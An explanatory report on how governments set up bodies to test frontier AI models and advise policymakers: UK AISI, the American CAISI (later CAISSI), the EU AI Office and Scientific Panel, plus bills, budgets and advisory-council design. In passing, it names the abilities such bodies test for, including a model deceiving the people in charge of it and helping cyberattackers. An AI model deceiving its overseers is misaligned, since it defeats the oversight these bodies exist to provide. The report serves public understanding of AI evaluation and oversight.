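# How governments set up bodies to evaluate frontier AI and advise on capability tradeoffs

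## What a government evaluation body does and who decides

A government evaluation body is a public organisation that tests the most capable AI models and reports the results to policymakers. Britain founded the first one, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In the European Union, the AI Office does this job as part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

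Before these bodies existed, the companies that built the models ran most of the tests on them, and nobody outside could check the results. The UK government gave that as a reason for stepping in, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It added that tests bearing on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only a state can bring. It also said the new institute would not regulate, label any model "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Somebody else therefore has to make those decisions, and much of the value of the testing depends on how the results reach that person.

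### One decision and the three parties to it

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's security team could use it to find and fix a flaw in the hospital's systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaw and break in. The government could let the company release the model to everyone now, press it to release the model first to defenders (security teams, maintainers of widely used software, and operators of power and water supplies), or press it to hold the model back.

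The assessment staff are employees who test whether the model can break into copies of real networks, first with its safeguards on and then with them off. They report how often it succeeds and what they lacked the time or means to try. An advisory council of appointed outside experts then considers what the results mean. For example, it may ask whether the copied network resembles a hospital's, how quickly hospitals install security fixes, and whether a criminal gang could get the same help elsewhere. Council members have no vote on what happens next. The decision maker, who may be a minister, a regulator, a president or a legislature, decides and answers for the decision in public.

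The decision maker sends the evaluation body a question and a date by which an answer would be useful. The staff report their results to the council, which then advises the decision maker through either a briefing (a short account of what is known, produced in days or weeks) or a pros-and-cons study (a longer analysis that compares the same effects across several options). Some governments also accept a duty to respond, which requires the decision maker to answer the advice, usually in writing and by a deadline.

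Real cases are rarely this simple. In November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute sent a four-page letter directly to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risks of AI that builds its own successors (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the day after its date, including the directors' statement that they "remain highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). European officials and lawmakers, by contrast, disagree in public over whether their AI law is strong enough, so a decision maker there hears several views at once (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

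In Britain, the company rather than a minister decides whether to release a model, because the institute tests under voluntary agreements and has no say over release. Ministers can decide how the government responds. They can ask for a delay, warn hospitals, pay for better defences, or bring a bill to Parliament. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the press release that followed the letter, lists choices of this kind, including a new cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham and a further £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

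### What the staff measure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes every few months, so a body that evaluates frontier AI has to keep testing new models.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can complete a simulated cyberattack. The UK government's founding paper set out four areas for early work: help a model could give attackers in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology; wider harms to society, such as manipulation; the strength of a model's safeguards; and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge of it. In a typical finding, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, as ITPro reported in *AI could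 soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

Uplift is a narrower quantity that measures how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools that person already had. Suppose 100 moderately skilled volunteers try to break into a copied network using ordinary tools, and 10 succeed. Another 100 try with the new model, and 35 succeed. The uplift is 25 percentage points. But if 30 of them would have succeeded with a free model already available online, the new model's success rate is still 35%, while its uplift is only 5 points. An assessment that reports only the success rate omits the uplift, which bears most directly on the decision to release the model.

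The UK government warned in the founding paper that evaluators can underestimate what a system is able to do, and that evaluations may never establish the full limits of a model. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If a model takes over a copied network during a test, it has that capability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the staff may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

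### Why a test result leaves the choice open

Whether to release the flaw-finding model is a capability tradeoff, a choice in which allowing, delaying or restricting a capability brings both benefits and harms. Even a perfect test would provide only some of what decision-makers need. The figures below are invented and based on a major attack costing £2 billion.

| Option | Gain from earlier repairs | Chance of a major attack | Expected loss | Balance |
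|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | £300m | 10% | £200m | +£100m |
| Defenders first | £250m | 3% | £60m | +£190m |
| Hold back | £0 | 2% | £40m | −£40m |

The expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause. With these numbers, a minister who cares only about the average outcome chooses the release to defenders.

The same test results can lead to a different decision if the alternatives or the minister change. Suppose another developer is about to publish an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, with the same skill. Giving defenders a head start now achieves little, since attackers will have an equivalent tool within weeks. If the chance of an attack under that option rises from 3% to 8%, its expected loss becomes £160 million and its balance falls to £90 million, which makes immediate release slightly better. Under the original figures,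 a different minister might refuse to accept more than a 2.5% chance of a £2 billion attack, whatever the average gain. Only holding back meets that limit, although it has the worst balance of the three options.

So one set of test results can support any of the three choices. The benefit figure came from knowledge of how quickly organisations fix their software, the alternatives from a survey of rival models, and the 2.5% limit from a judgement about how much risk the public should bear. Assessment staff can help with the survey of rival models. The AI Security Institute has compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern lasts and a government persuades a company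 to hold a model back for a year, models with similar skills will probably be free to download well before the year ends.

Capability and harm can also change at different rates. Burnham told the committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The number of attacks depends on attackers' motives and their targets' defences as well as on the models, so the decision maker needs attack counts as well as laboratory measurements of how quickly capability doubles.

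### Why governments separate advice from decision

One reason to separate testing from decision-making is expertise. Few people can build a realistic test network and tell a real break-in from a lucky guess, and that skill does not qualify them to set the 2.5% limit. Ministers are equipped to set the limit but not to run the tests.

Accountability is the strongest reason in a democracy. If a release goes wrong, or if a delay leaves hospitals without a tool that would have protected them, voters and legislators need someone they can question and remove, and nobody elected the directors of UK AISI. Burnham had to face a committee of Parliament, where he argued that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

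Separating advice from decisions also protects the advisers and their findings. Staff who had to defend a ban would have a motive to make the test results look worse, and staff who had approved a release would have a motive to play down a bad result that came in later. Where testing is voluntary, a company also has less reason to hand over an unreleased model to a body that could then forbid its sale.

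The jobs of evaluating risks and deciding what to do about them overlap. Staff choose which tasks to test and what score to call serious, and both choices depend on their view of which harms matter. A council that describes a risk as "moderate" has partly made a recommendation. Advisers should state such choices openly so that the decision maker can overrule them knowingly.

The main objection is that a decision maker can ignore advice that isn't binding, or put pressure on the people who give it. Recent events in the United States support this objection. CAISSI is a division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics quoted in the story fear that the centre could alter or mute its findings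 to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. The story also says that the centre stopped publishing its research, and that Congress asked why in August. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, has since listed a guide to handling incidents in AI training and testing under the CAISSI name, but Congress had asked about reports on how particular models performed.

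The objection is correct that a body without a vote has only as much influence as its listener allows. Burnham published his advisers' warning and called for international rules. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as WSOC-TV reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. This limit does not justify giving advisers a vote, which would blur accountability and give them a stake in their own findings. Publishing the advice and requiring a response make it harder to ignore without changing who decides.

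### What the current bodies can compel

An evaluation body may need the power to make a company hand over a model, since its staff cannot test a model they cannot access. It can have this power without having any power over a minister's decision.

UK AISI has neither. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to all the companies' new models. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that by October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

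CAISSI also works by agreement with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre can test open-weight models without an agreement, and in April 2026 it evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

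Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August and can run its own evaluation if the answers fall short, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission therefore handles both testing and enforcement, while its Scientific Panel of independent experts advises on matters such as evaluation methods, as The Brussels Times reported. Legal power has not guaranteed quick access. The New Indian Express reported that the EU waited months to test Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, after US export control orders. The evaluation unit also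 had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

| Body | Whom it serves | Does it test models itself? | Can it compel companies? | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | British ministers, as a directorate of the science department | Yes | No; companies give access voluntarily | Cavanaugh and Camilleri; The Indian Express |
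| CAISSI | The US Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office | Yes | No; it tests unreleased models by agreement | ABC News; NIST |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, of which it is part | Yes, through its own evaluation unit | Yes; binding requests, evaluations, market restrictions and fines, under the Commission's powers | Mondaq; Stan |
| EU Scientific Panel | The AI Office and national authorities | No; it advises on how to test | No | The Brussels Times |

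## Choosing a host, a legal basis and a budget

The founders of an evaluation body must decide whom it serves, which department hosts it, whether it rests on a statute, what access to models it can demand and how much money it gets. In 2023 Britain and the United States made nearly the same choices. Each government put its new body in a civilian department of the executive, gave it no statute and relied on companies to provide models voluntarily. Three years later the British prime minister quotes his institute's warnings to Parliament, while the White House has removed a director of the American centre and stopped its public reports. Legal form alone therefore cannot explain how much influence such a body has. Money, personal ties and the attitude of the politicians in charge also affect it, and a founder can secure some of these in advance.

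### Whom the body serves

A body that serves the executive works for the people who make most of the urgent decisions about new models. It can handle classified information and reach a minister the same day. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits UK AISI with such ties across government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ (Britain's communications intelligence agency) became its interim director, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre. The drawback is that ministers who dislike a finding also control the staff's jobs, funding and permission to publish.

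A regulator can act on a bad result without persuading a minister first. The European Commission, for example, can now impose a fine or a market restriction after running its own tests. But companies may be less candid with a regulator, because fear of a penalty gives them good reason to hand over only what the law requires.

American legislators have tried to avoid that problem. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is the text of a bill that would write CAISI into law. Under the bill, if a company gave the centre information, no American government, federal or local, could use it to regulate the company's related activity. Companies could then speak more freely, but regulators who wanted to act on a danger would have to find evidence elsewhere.

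A body that serves the legislature does not depend on ministers and can give the same analysis to members of every party. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, has proposed a Congressional Futures Office to advise the US Congress on science and technology. Congress could later close such an office, as it did its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The new office would still fill a gap, because when CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, members of Congress could ask why but had few ways to check the models themselves.

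A congressional office would probably be better at comparing policies than at testing unreleased models, because developers share those models with the executive under agreements that don't include Congress. A government that wants tests before release will usually need a body under the executive or a regulator. The legislature can then ask that body for regular reports. H.R. 9363 would require an annual report on the centre's budget, goals and any staffing gaps.

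### Which department hosts it

CAISI sits inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defended that choice before a House committee in January 2026. He said the centre should concentrate on what NIST does well, because good standards help AI spread through many industries (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). A civilian host also makes it easier to publish findings. Analysts quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, thought CAISI would be unlikely to keep sharing them if security agencies took more control.

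The case against Commerce is that its main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with warning about a profitable product. For this reason, some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department has expertise in military uses, and the State Department has expertise in diplomacy.

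Representative Josh Gottheimer would go further and assign model reviews to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter when testers need to know what weapons a hostile state is trying to build. But secrecy would also keep a hospital's security team from reading most of the results.

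The British arrangement avoids much of this difficulty. A science department hosts UK AISI, which works with security agencies for their expertise. H.R. 9363 would allow something similar in the United States, since it would keep the centre in NIST and let it run both classified and unclassified evaluations. A founder who starts with a civilian host can add cleared staff later, which looks much easier than starting inside an intelligence agency and trying to publish later.

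### The American centre from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The centre still kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons.

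The more serious trouble began in April 2026, when the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives those ties as the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. The administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director.

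Meanwhile, White House officials told the centre in May to take down an announcement of its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June several officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Both accounts come from unnamed people in the Hindustan Times story, who also said that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because those officials thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

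The tests continued, but they had little visible effect on policy. CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to Mythos and Fable in June, but Transformer concluded that the test results had little influence on that decision. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the list of participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

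The centre became CAISSI in the autumn, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). In October a Reuters story published by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. The November report of an informal reporting line, carried by ABC News, is consistent with that plan. Both stories rely on unnamed officials.

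Critics see this step as a loss of independence, with good reason after the events of the summer. Cairncross helped stop the public assessments, and he is one of the two people the officials would report to. He also helps make the policies that the test results bear on. Even without ordering a false result, someone in that position could ask for an easier test or keep an awkward finding from being published.

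Others see the same step as a gain in influence. A White House official told The Information, the news site that published the October report, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should work closer to the people deciding AI policy. The summer's events also support this argument, since CAISI was fairly independent when it tested Anthropic's model but still could not get policymakers to listen.

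Both readings could be right, because staff can get officials to listen and lose the freedom to publish at the same time. But that attention depends on two officials who may leave or lose interest, while the lack of published reports already affects Congress, researchers and the companies' customers. When the Associated Press published its November story, the centre still had no permanent director and its allocation was still $10 million. The critics have stronger evidence, but it is incomplete because influence over secret decisions would be hard to see from outside.

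### Statute or executive decision

An executive decision is the quickest way to set up the body. Ministers can hire people, sign agreements with companies and change the body's tasks as models change, without waiting for a vote. But the next minister can reverse those decisions just as quickly. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the effort to write CAISI into law, told the January hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to set up a new agency.

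Obernolte and four colleagues introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June 2026. Transformer argues that a statute would protect the centre from political influence and help it attract talent. Judging by the events of 2026, the text sent to the House Science Committee in June would provide only some of that protection.

| What happened in 2026 | What H.R. 9363 would change |
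|---|---|
| The White House forced out the director after four days | Very little. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal |
| Officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments | The director would have a legal power to publish them, but no duty to do so |
| The White House left the centre out of a major programme | The director would have a seat in any process on AI policy that the president's office convenes |
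| Staff received a request to report informally to the White House | The director could send advice directly to the National Security Council and to Kratsios's office. The text does not forbid informal reporting |
| The administration changed the centre's name | The law would fix a name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and a place in NIST |

The seat in White House discussions is probably the most valuable of these changes. It would give the centre a right to access it now has to seek informally, and its staff could stay where they are. The bill does less for the centre's independence. A president could still press the commerce secretary to dismiss the director, and a director who feared dismissal could choose to publish nothing. A stronger law would give the director a fixed term and set a deadline for publishing each assessment, with an exception for classified details.

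Statutes can also lock in provisions that turn out to be wrong. H.R. 9363 would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts at special pay rates of up to the vice president's salary. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte proposed removing the cap of 15 but withdrew the idea because nobody yet knew the right number. The section would expire five years after becoming law. This would force Congress to look at the centre again, but it would also let opponents end the centre simply by blocking renewal.

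A government that needs tests soon can set up the body by executive decision and write the law after the body has started work. Congress is now trying to do roughly this for CAISSI. The law should cover the points on which the executive has already overruled the centre, especially the choice of director and the right to publish.

### What access to models it can demand

Voluntary testing is also faster. A company that trusts the testers may show them more than a law would require, such as a version of the model without its safeguards. But companies can delay or withdraw access, and another government can press them to do so, as happened when UK AISI went 17 days without some American models.

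The American government has kept its formal rules voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let federal agencies examine certain very capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and the final version rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The order put the Treasury Department, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing the classified tests (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

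The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still asking to see it two months later. Five senators warned that customers may turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict when Washington will restrict an American one. They asked for a public process based in statute.

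Their complaint suggests that the scheme is not fully voluntary. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to two models, so a company that declines a test knows that officials have other ways to stop a release. It faces some of the pressure of a compulsory system, but without published rules it could use to predict what officials will do.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead without doing so if the agency missed its deadline.

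That last rule limits delay, but it would also make the law's effectiveness depend on whether the agency can finish on time. The European Commission faced a similar problem when it took up its new powers with an evaluation unit of only 36 staff, since a legal right to a model is of little use without enough people to test it.

On 4 June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have used private auditors to ease the shortage. The draft would have moved CAISI from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department and had it license the organisations that audit models. Lau and colleagues report that the largest developers would have faced two outside audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Transformer notes that they would not have had to follow the auditors' recommendations.

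Licensed auditors could examine more models than a small government team. But a firm may be lenient with the customer who pays it, especially if the customer can choose another auditor next year. CAISI could reduce this risk by repeating a sample of the audits itself and withdrawing the licence of any firm whose results were consistently too favourable. CAISI would still need skilled assessors to do that, so outside auditors would not remove the need for a strong public body.

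### How much money it gets

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million because it includes $5 million from a loan. The loan totals $10 million over two years and comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. No other outlet cited here mentions it.

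The comparisons with Britain are also consistent. ABC News reports that CAISI gets about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. CAISI's budget is $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether the loan counts. Eight times the lower figure is $80 million and six times the higher is $90 million, so the two ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

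| Amount a year | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Money that Congress provided for CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same money plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | The limit in H.R. 9363 for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $80–90 million | UK AISI's budget, as the two published ratios imply |
| $100 million | The limit in the Great American AI Act draft for fiscal 2027 to 2029 |

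The two bills authorise these amounts but do not provide the money, which Congress would have to appropriate in a separate law. Even if Congress provided the full $20 million, the centre would have only a third more than it has this year with the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

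Obernolte also proposed including $100 million in H.R. 9363 when the committee met in June, but he withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer also reports that the House Appropriations Committee set a ceiling of $20 million. Kratsios told the committee in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, partly because private companies can pay testers much more, FedScoop reported.

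Some evidence suggests that more funding leads to better testing. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding, or close to twice as much per person. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. However, companies choose what to put in these reports, and CAISI may have found weaknesses that it could not make public.

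A founder can work out a first budget from the number of models the body has to test and the deadline for each. Suppose 12 models arrive in a year and each needs ten people for four weeks. That comes to 480 weeks of work, or about 11 full-time staff if each person works 44 weeks a year. But if four of the models arrive in the same month and each has a 30-day deadline, the body needs 40 people at once. If it had budgeted for the yearly average of 11, it would have to skip tests or miss deadlines just when developers were competing to release new models.

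Funding the body by annual vote lets the legislature check its work, but staff may hesitate to leave secure jobs if next year's budget is uncertain. A loan is worse for hiring, since it runs out and the borrower has to repay it. Fees from developers could grow with the number of models, but a body that relied on them would have a reason to please the developers that pay the most. Public funding committed for several years, with a smaller reserve for busy months, would avoid most of these problems.

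OpenAI has also called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. The company has worked with the centre since the Biden administration, so it can judge the centre's skill, but it may prefer a civilian tester it knows to a security agency that could delay a release. Its support is therefore weak evidence of how large a budget CAISI needs to serve the public.

### Where the American bills stood in December 2026

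The committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By then, Obernolte and Trahan had split their larger draft into 11 bills so that different committees could work on them. They put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that Trahan had revised that bill and that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version.

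| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported status | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Write CAISI into law inside NIST, with voluntary testing and up to $20 million a year | Through committee in June; no House vote by 17 September | Roll Call; Saxena |
| Great American AI Act | Move CAISI out of NIST, license auditors and allow $100 million a year | A draft that its sponsors split into 11 bills | Transformer; Saxena |
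| FRONTIER Act, revised | Use independent organisations to check models and let the government block dangerous ones | New text from Trahan, without Obernolte | Hashim and colleagues |
| American AI Security Act | Require developers to give the NSA access before release | Before two House committees since November | MeriTalk |
| MONITOR Act | Require a government licence before a company releases an advanced model | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Hashim and colleagues |
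| SAFE AI Act | Place government testers inside companies and let the commerce secretary block a release | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties | Hashim and colleagues |

The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI's role the most, because it would let the centre limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. That would make the centre a regulator as well as a tester. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then the tests in use when the bill passed would probably be out of date, so the centre would need money to develop new ones in the meantime.

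House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but President Trump can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees room for agreement between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Until a law passes, the administration can keep changing the centre's leaders, name and publication rules without asking Congress.

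## Appointing an advisory council that has no vote

Governments often say that an advisory council "has no vote", which can mean any of several arrangements. The council's founder should decide which one is meant before inviting anyone to join.

### Three meanings of "no vote"

If an advisory council has no vote, that usually means it cannot vote on the government's decision. A minister deciding whether to press a company to hold back the flaw-finding model can refuse even if every council member advises her to do it.

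The phrase can also describe a single non-voting member of a board whose other members vote. A board might seat the head of the evaluation body this way, so that the other members could question the person who ran the tests without giving that person a say in approving the work.

Some councils also take no votes among themselves. Either the members argue until they agree on a text, or the chair records what they agree on and who disagrees about the rest. Such a council might tell the minister that all 12 members think the model would help criminals, but that four doubt a delay would achieve much.

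The founder of an advisory body can combine these arrangements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has advisory committees whose votes do not bind it. On the EU's AI Board, member governments vote on the Board's advice, while the AI Office attends without a vote.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because most of the experts on new technology worked for the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes an agency with a board of legislators at the top, an office of analysts under a director, and a separate council of outsiders.

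The board had six senators, six members of the House and the director, who had no vote. The two parties had equal numbers of senators and equal numbers of House members on the board. The board set the office's policies, appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. Its legislators could vote in Congress on the bills that the office's studies informed.

The outside council had 12 members. The board appointed ten of them from the public for staggered four-year terms, with a limit of two terms each. The heads of two other congressional agencies held the remaining seats. The council reviewed the office's work and findings when the board asked it to, so it had little to do on its own initiative. Emilio Daddario, the former congressman who had first proposed the office, testified in 1977 that Congress had invented the council in a hurry and that its role was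 "ill-defined".

From 1985 Congress capped the office at 143 employees, and it relied heavily on contractors. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, which set out options without recommending one. The law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so a government that copied this design for AI would have to remove that ban.

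Congress stopped the office's funding in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, made the main argument for the cut, which was that other congressional agencies could do the same studies, although he admitted that the office had "done a good job". A proposal to save money by moving most of the analysts to the Congressional Research Service failed.

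Critics had earlier complained that some studies took 18 months or more, so they arrived after Congress had made up its mind. Some Republicans had also thought the office was biased, above all in its work on President Reagan's missile defence plan. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of bias but also praised its independence and quality controls.

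Duplication alone is a poor explanation for the closure, since senators had raised it by 1979 and Congress kept funding the office for another 16 years. The office became vulnerable when a new majority wanted cuts and many of its members had no attachment to the studies. Having equal numbers from each party on the board did not prevent this. A committee's senior minority member could request a study, but only through the chair, who belonged to the majority.

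An AI evaluation body is less open to the criticism that it duplicates other offices' work, because few other offices can test an unreleased model. It could still lose one party's support. Letting a committee's senior minority member request a study directly would require few resources and give both parties a reason to keep the body.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board and council. The House included $6 million for this in a 2019 spending bill, but the final law left the money out.

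### The three EU bodies

The EU's AI Act divides the advisory role among three bodies. National governments sit on the AI Board, independent scientists on the Scientific Panel, and companies and campaign groups on the Advisory Forum.

#### The AI Board

Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, each member state sends one representative to the European Artificial Intelligence Board for a three-year term, renewable once. The Board's rules of procedure (2024) give each state one vote. Members try to reach consensus first, but if anyone asks for a formal vote, a simple majority of members decides.

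The AI Office attends the Board's meetings but cannot vote. It still has a good deal of influence because it calls the meetings, drafts the agenda and minutes, and chairs the Board's sub-groups. Founders of a similar body should therefore consider what else a non-voting participant controls. The Board's rules partly limit the AI Office's influence, since it should add a topic to the draft agenda if at least three states give reasons for it.

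Outside experts have much less influence. The Board can invite them to speak, but they cannot vote or help write its positions. Ireland chaired the Board's tenth meeting on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

#### The Scientific Panel

The Panel is the closest of the three to the advisory council that an evaluation body needs. Its 60 members serve in a personal capacity for two years and can be reappointed. Recruitment was slow. The European Commission called for candidates on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and announced the appointments almost a year later (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), only two months before it gained its enforcement powers.

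The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the Panel. Each member state should have between one and three nationals on it, if enough qualified people apply. The same applies to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the EU's single market. Together, these 30 countries must supply at least four-fifths of the members. These limits constrain a panel of 60, because one seat for each country would fill half of it.

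The European Commission's published membership list includes at least one national of every member state. Eleven members, one fewer than the maximum, come from outside the 30 countries. Most members work in universities.

The Panel's sixty members are too many to draft a report together, so for each task the Commission, after consulting the chair, may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. The Panel recommends a chair by majority vote, but the Commission appoints the chair. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

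Members can also start work on their own initiative, such as alerting the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the regulation provides fees only for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks the AI Office requested. A member who spots a danger the AI Office has overlooked must therefore work on it unpaid. A government setting up a similar council could fix this by giving the chair a small budget for such work.

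Getting information from companies takes more support. A rapporteur needs the backing of 20 members, a third of the Panel, to ask for a formal request to a company. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Shrishak's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* asked the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets from the draft rules because members already had a legal duty of secrecy, but the final text kept the protection. Shrishak's argument is good where members have signed confidentiality declarations, although every extra reader increases the risk of a leak.

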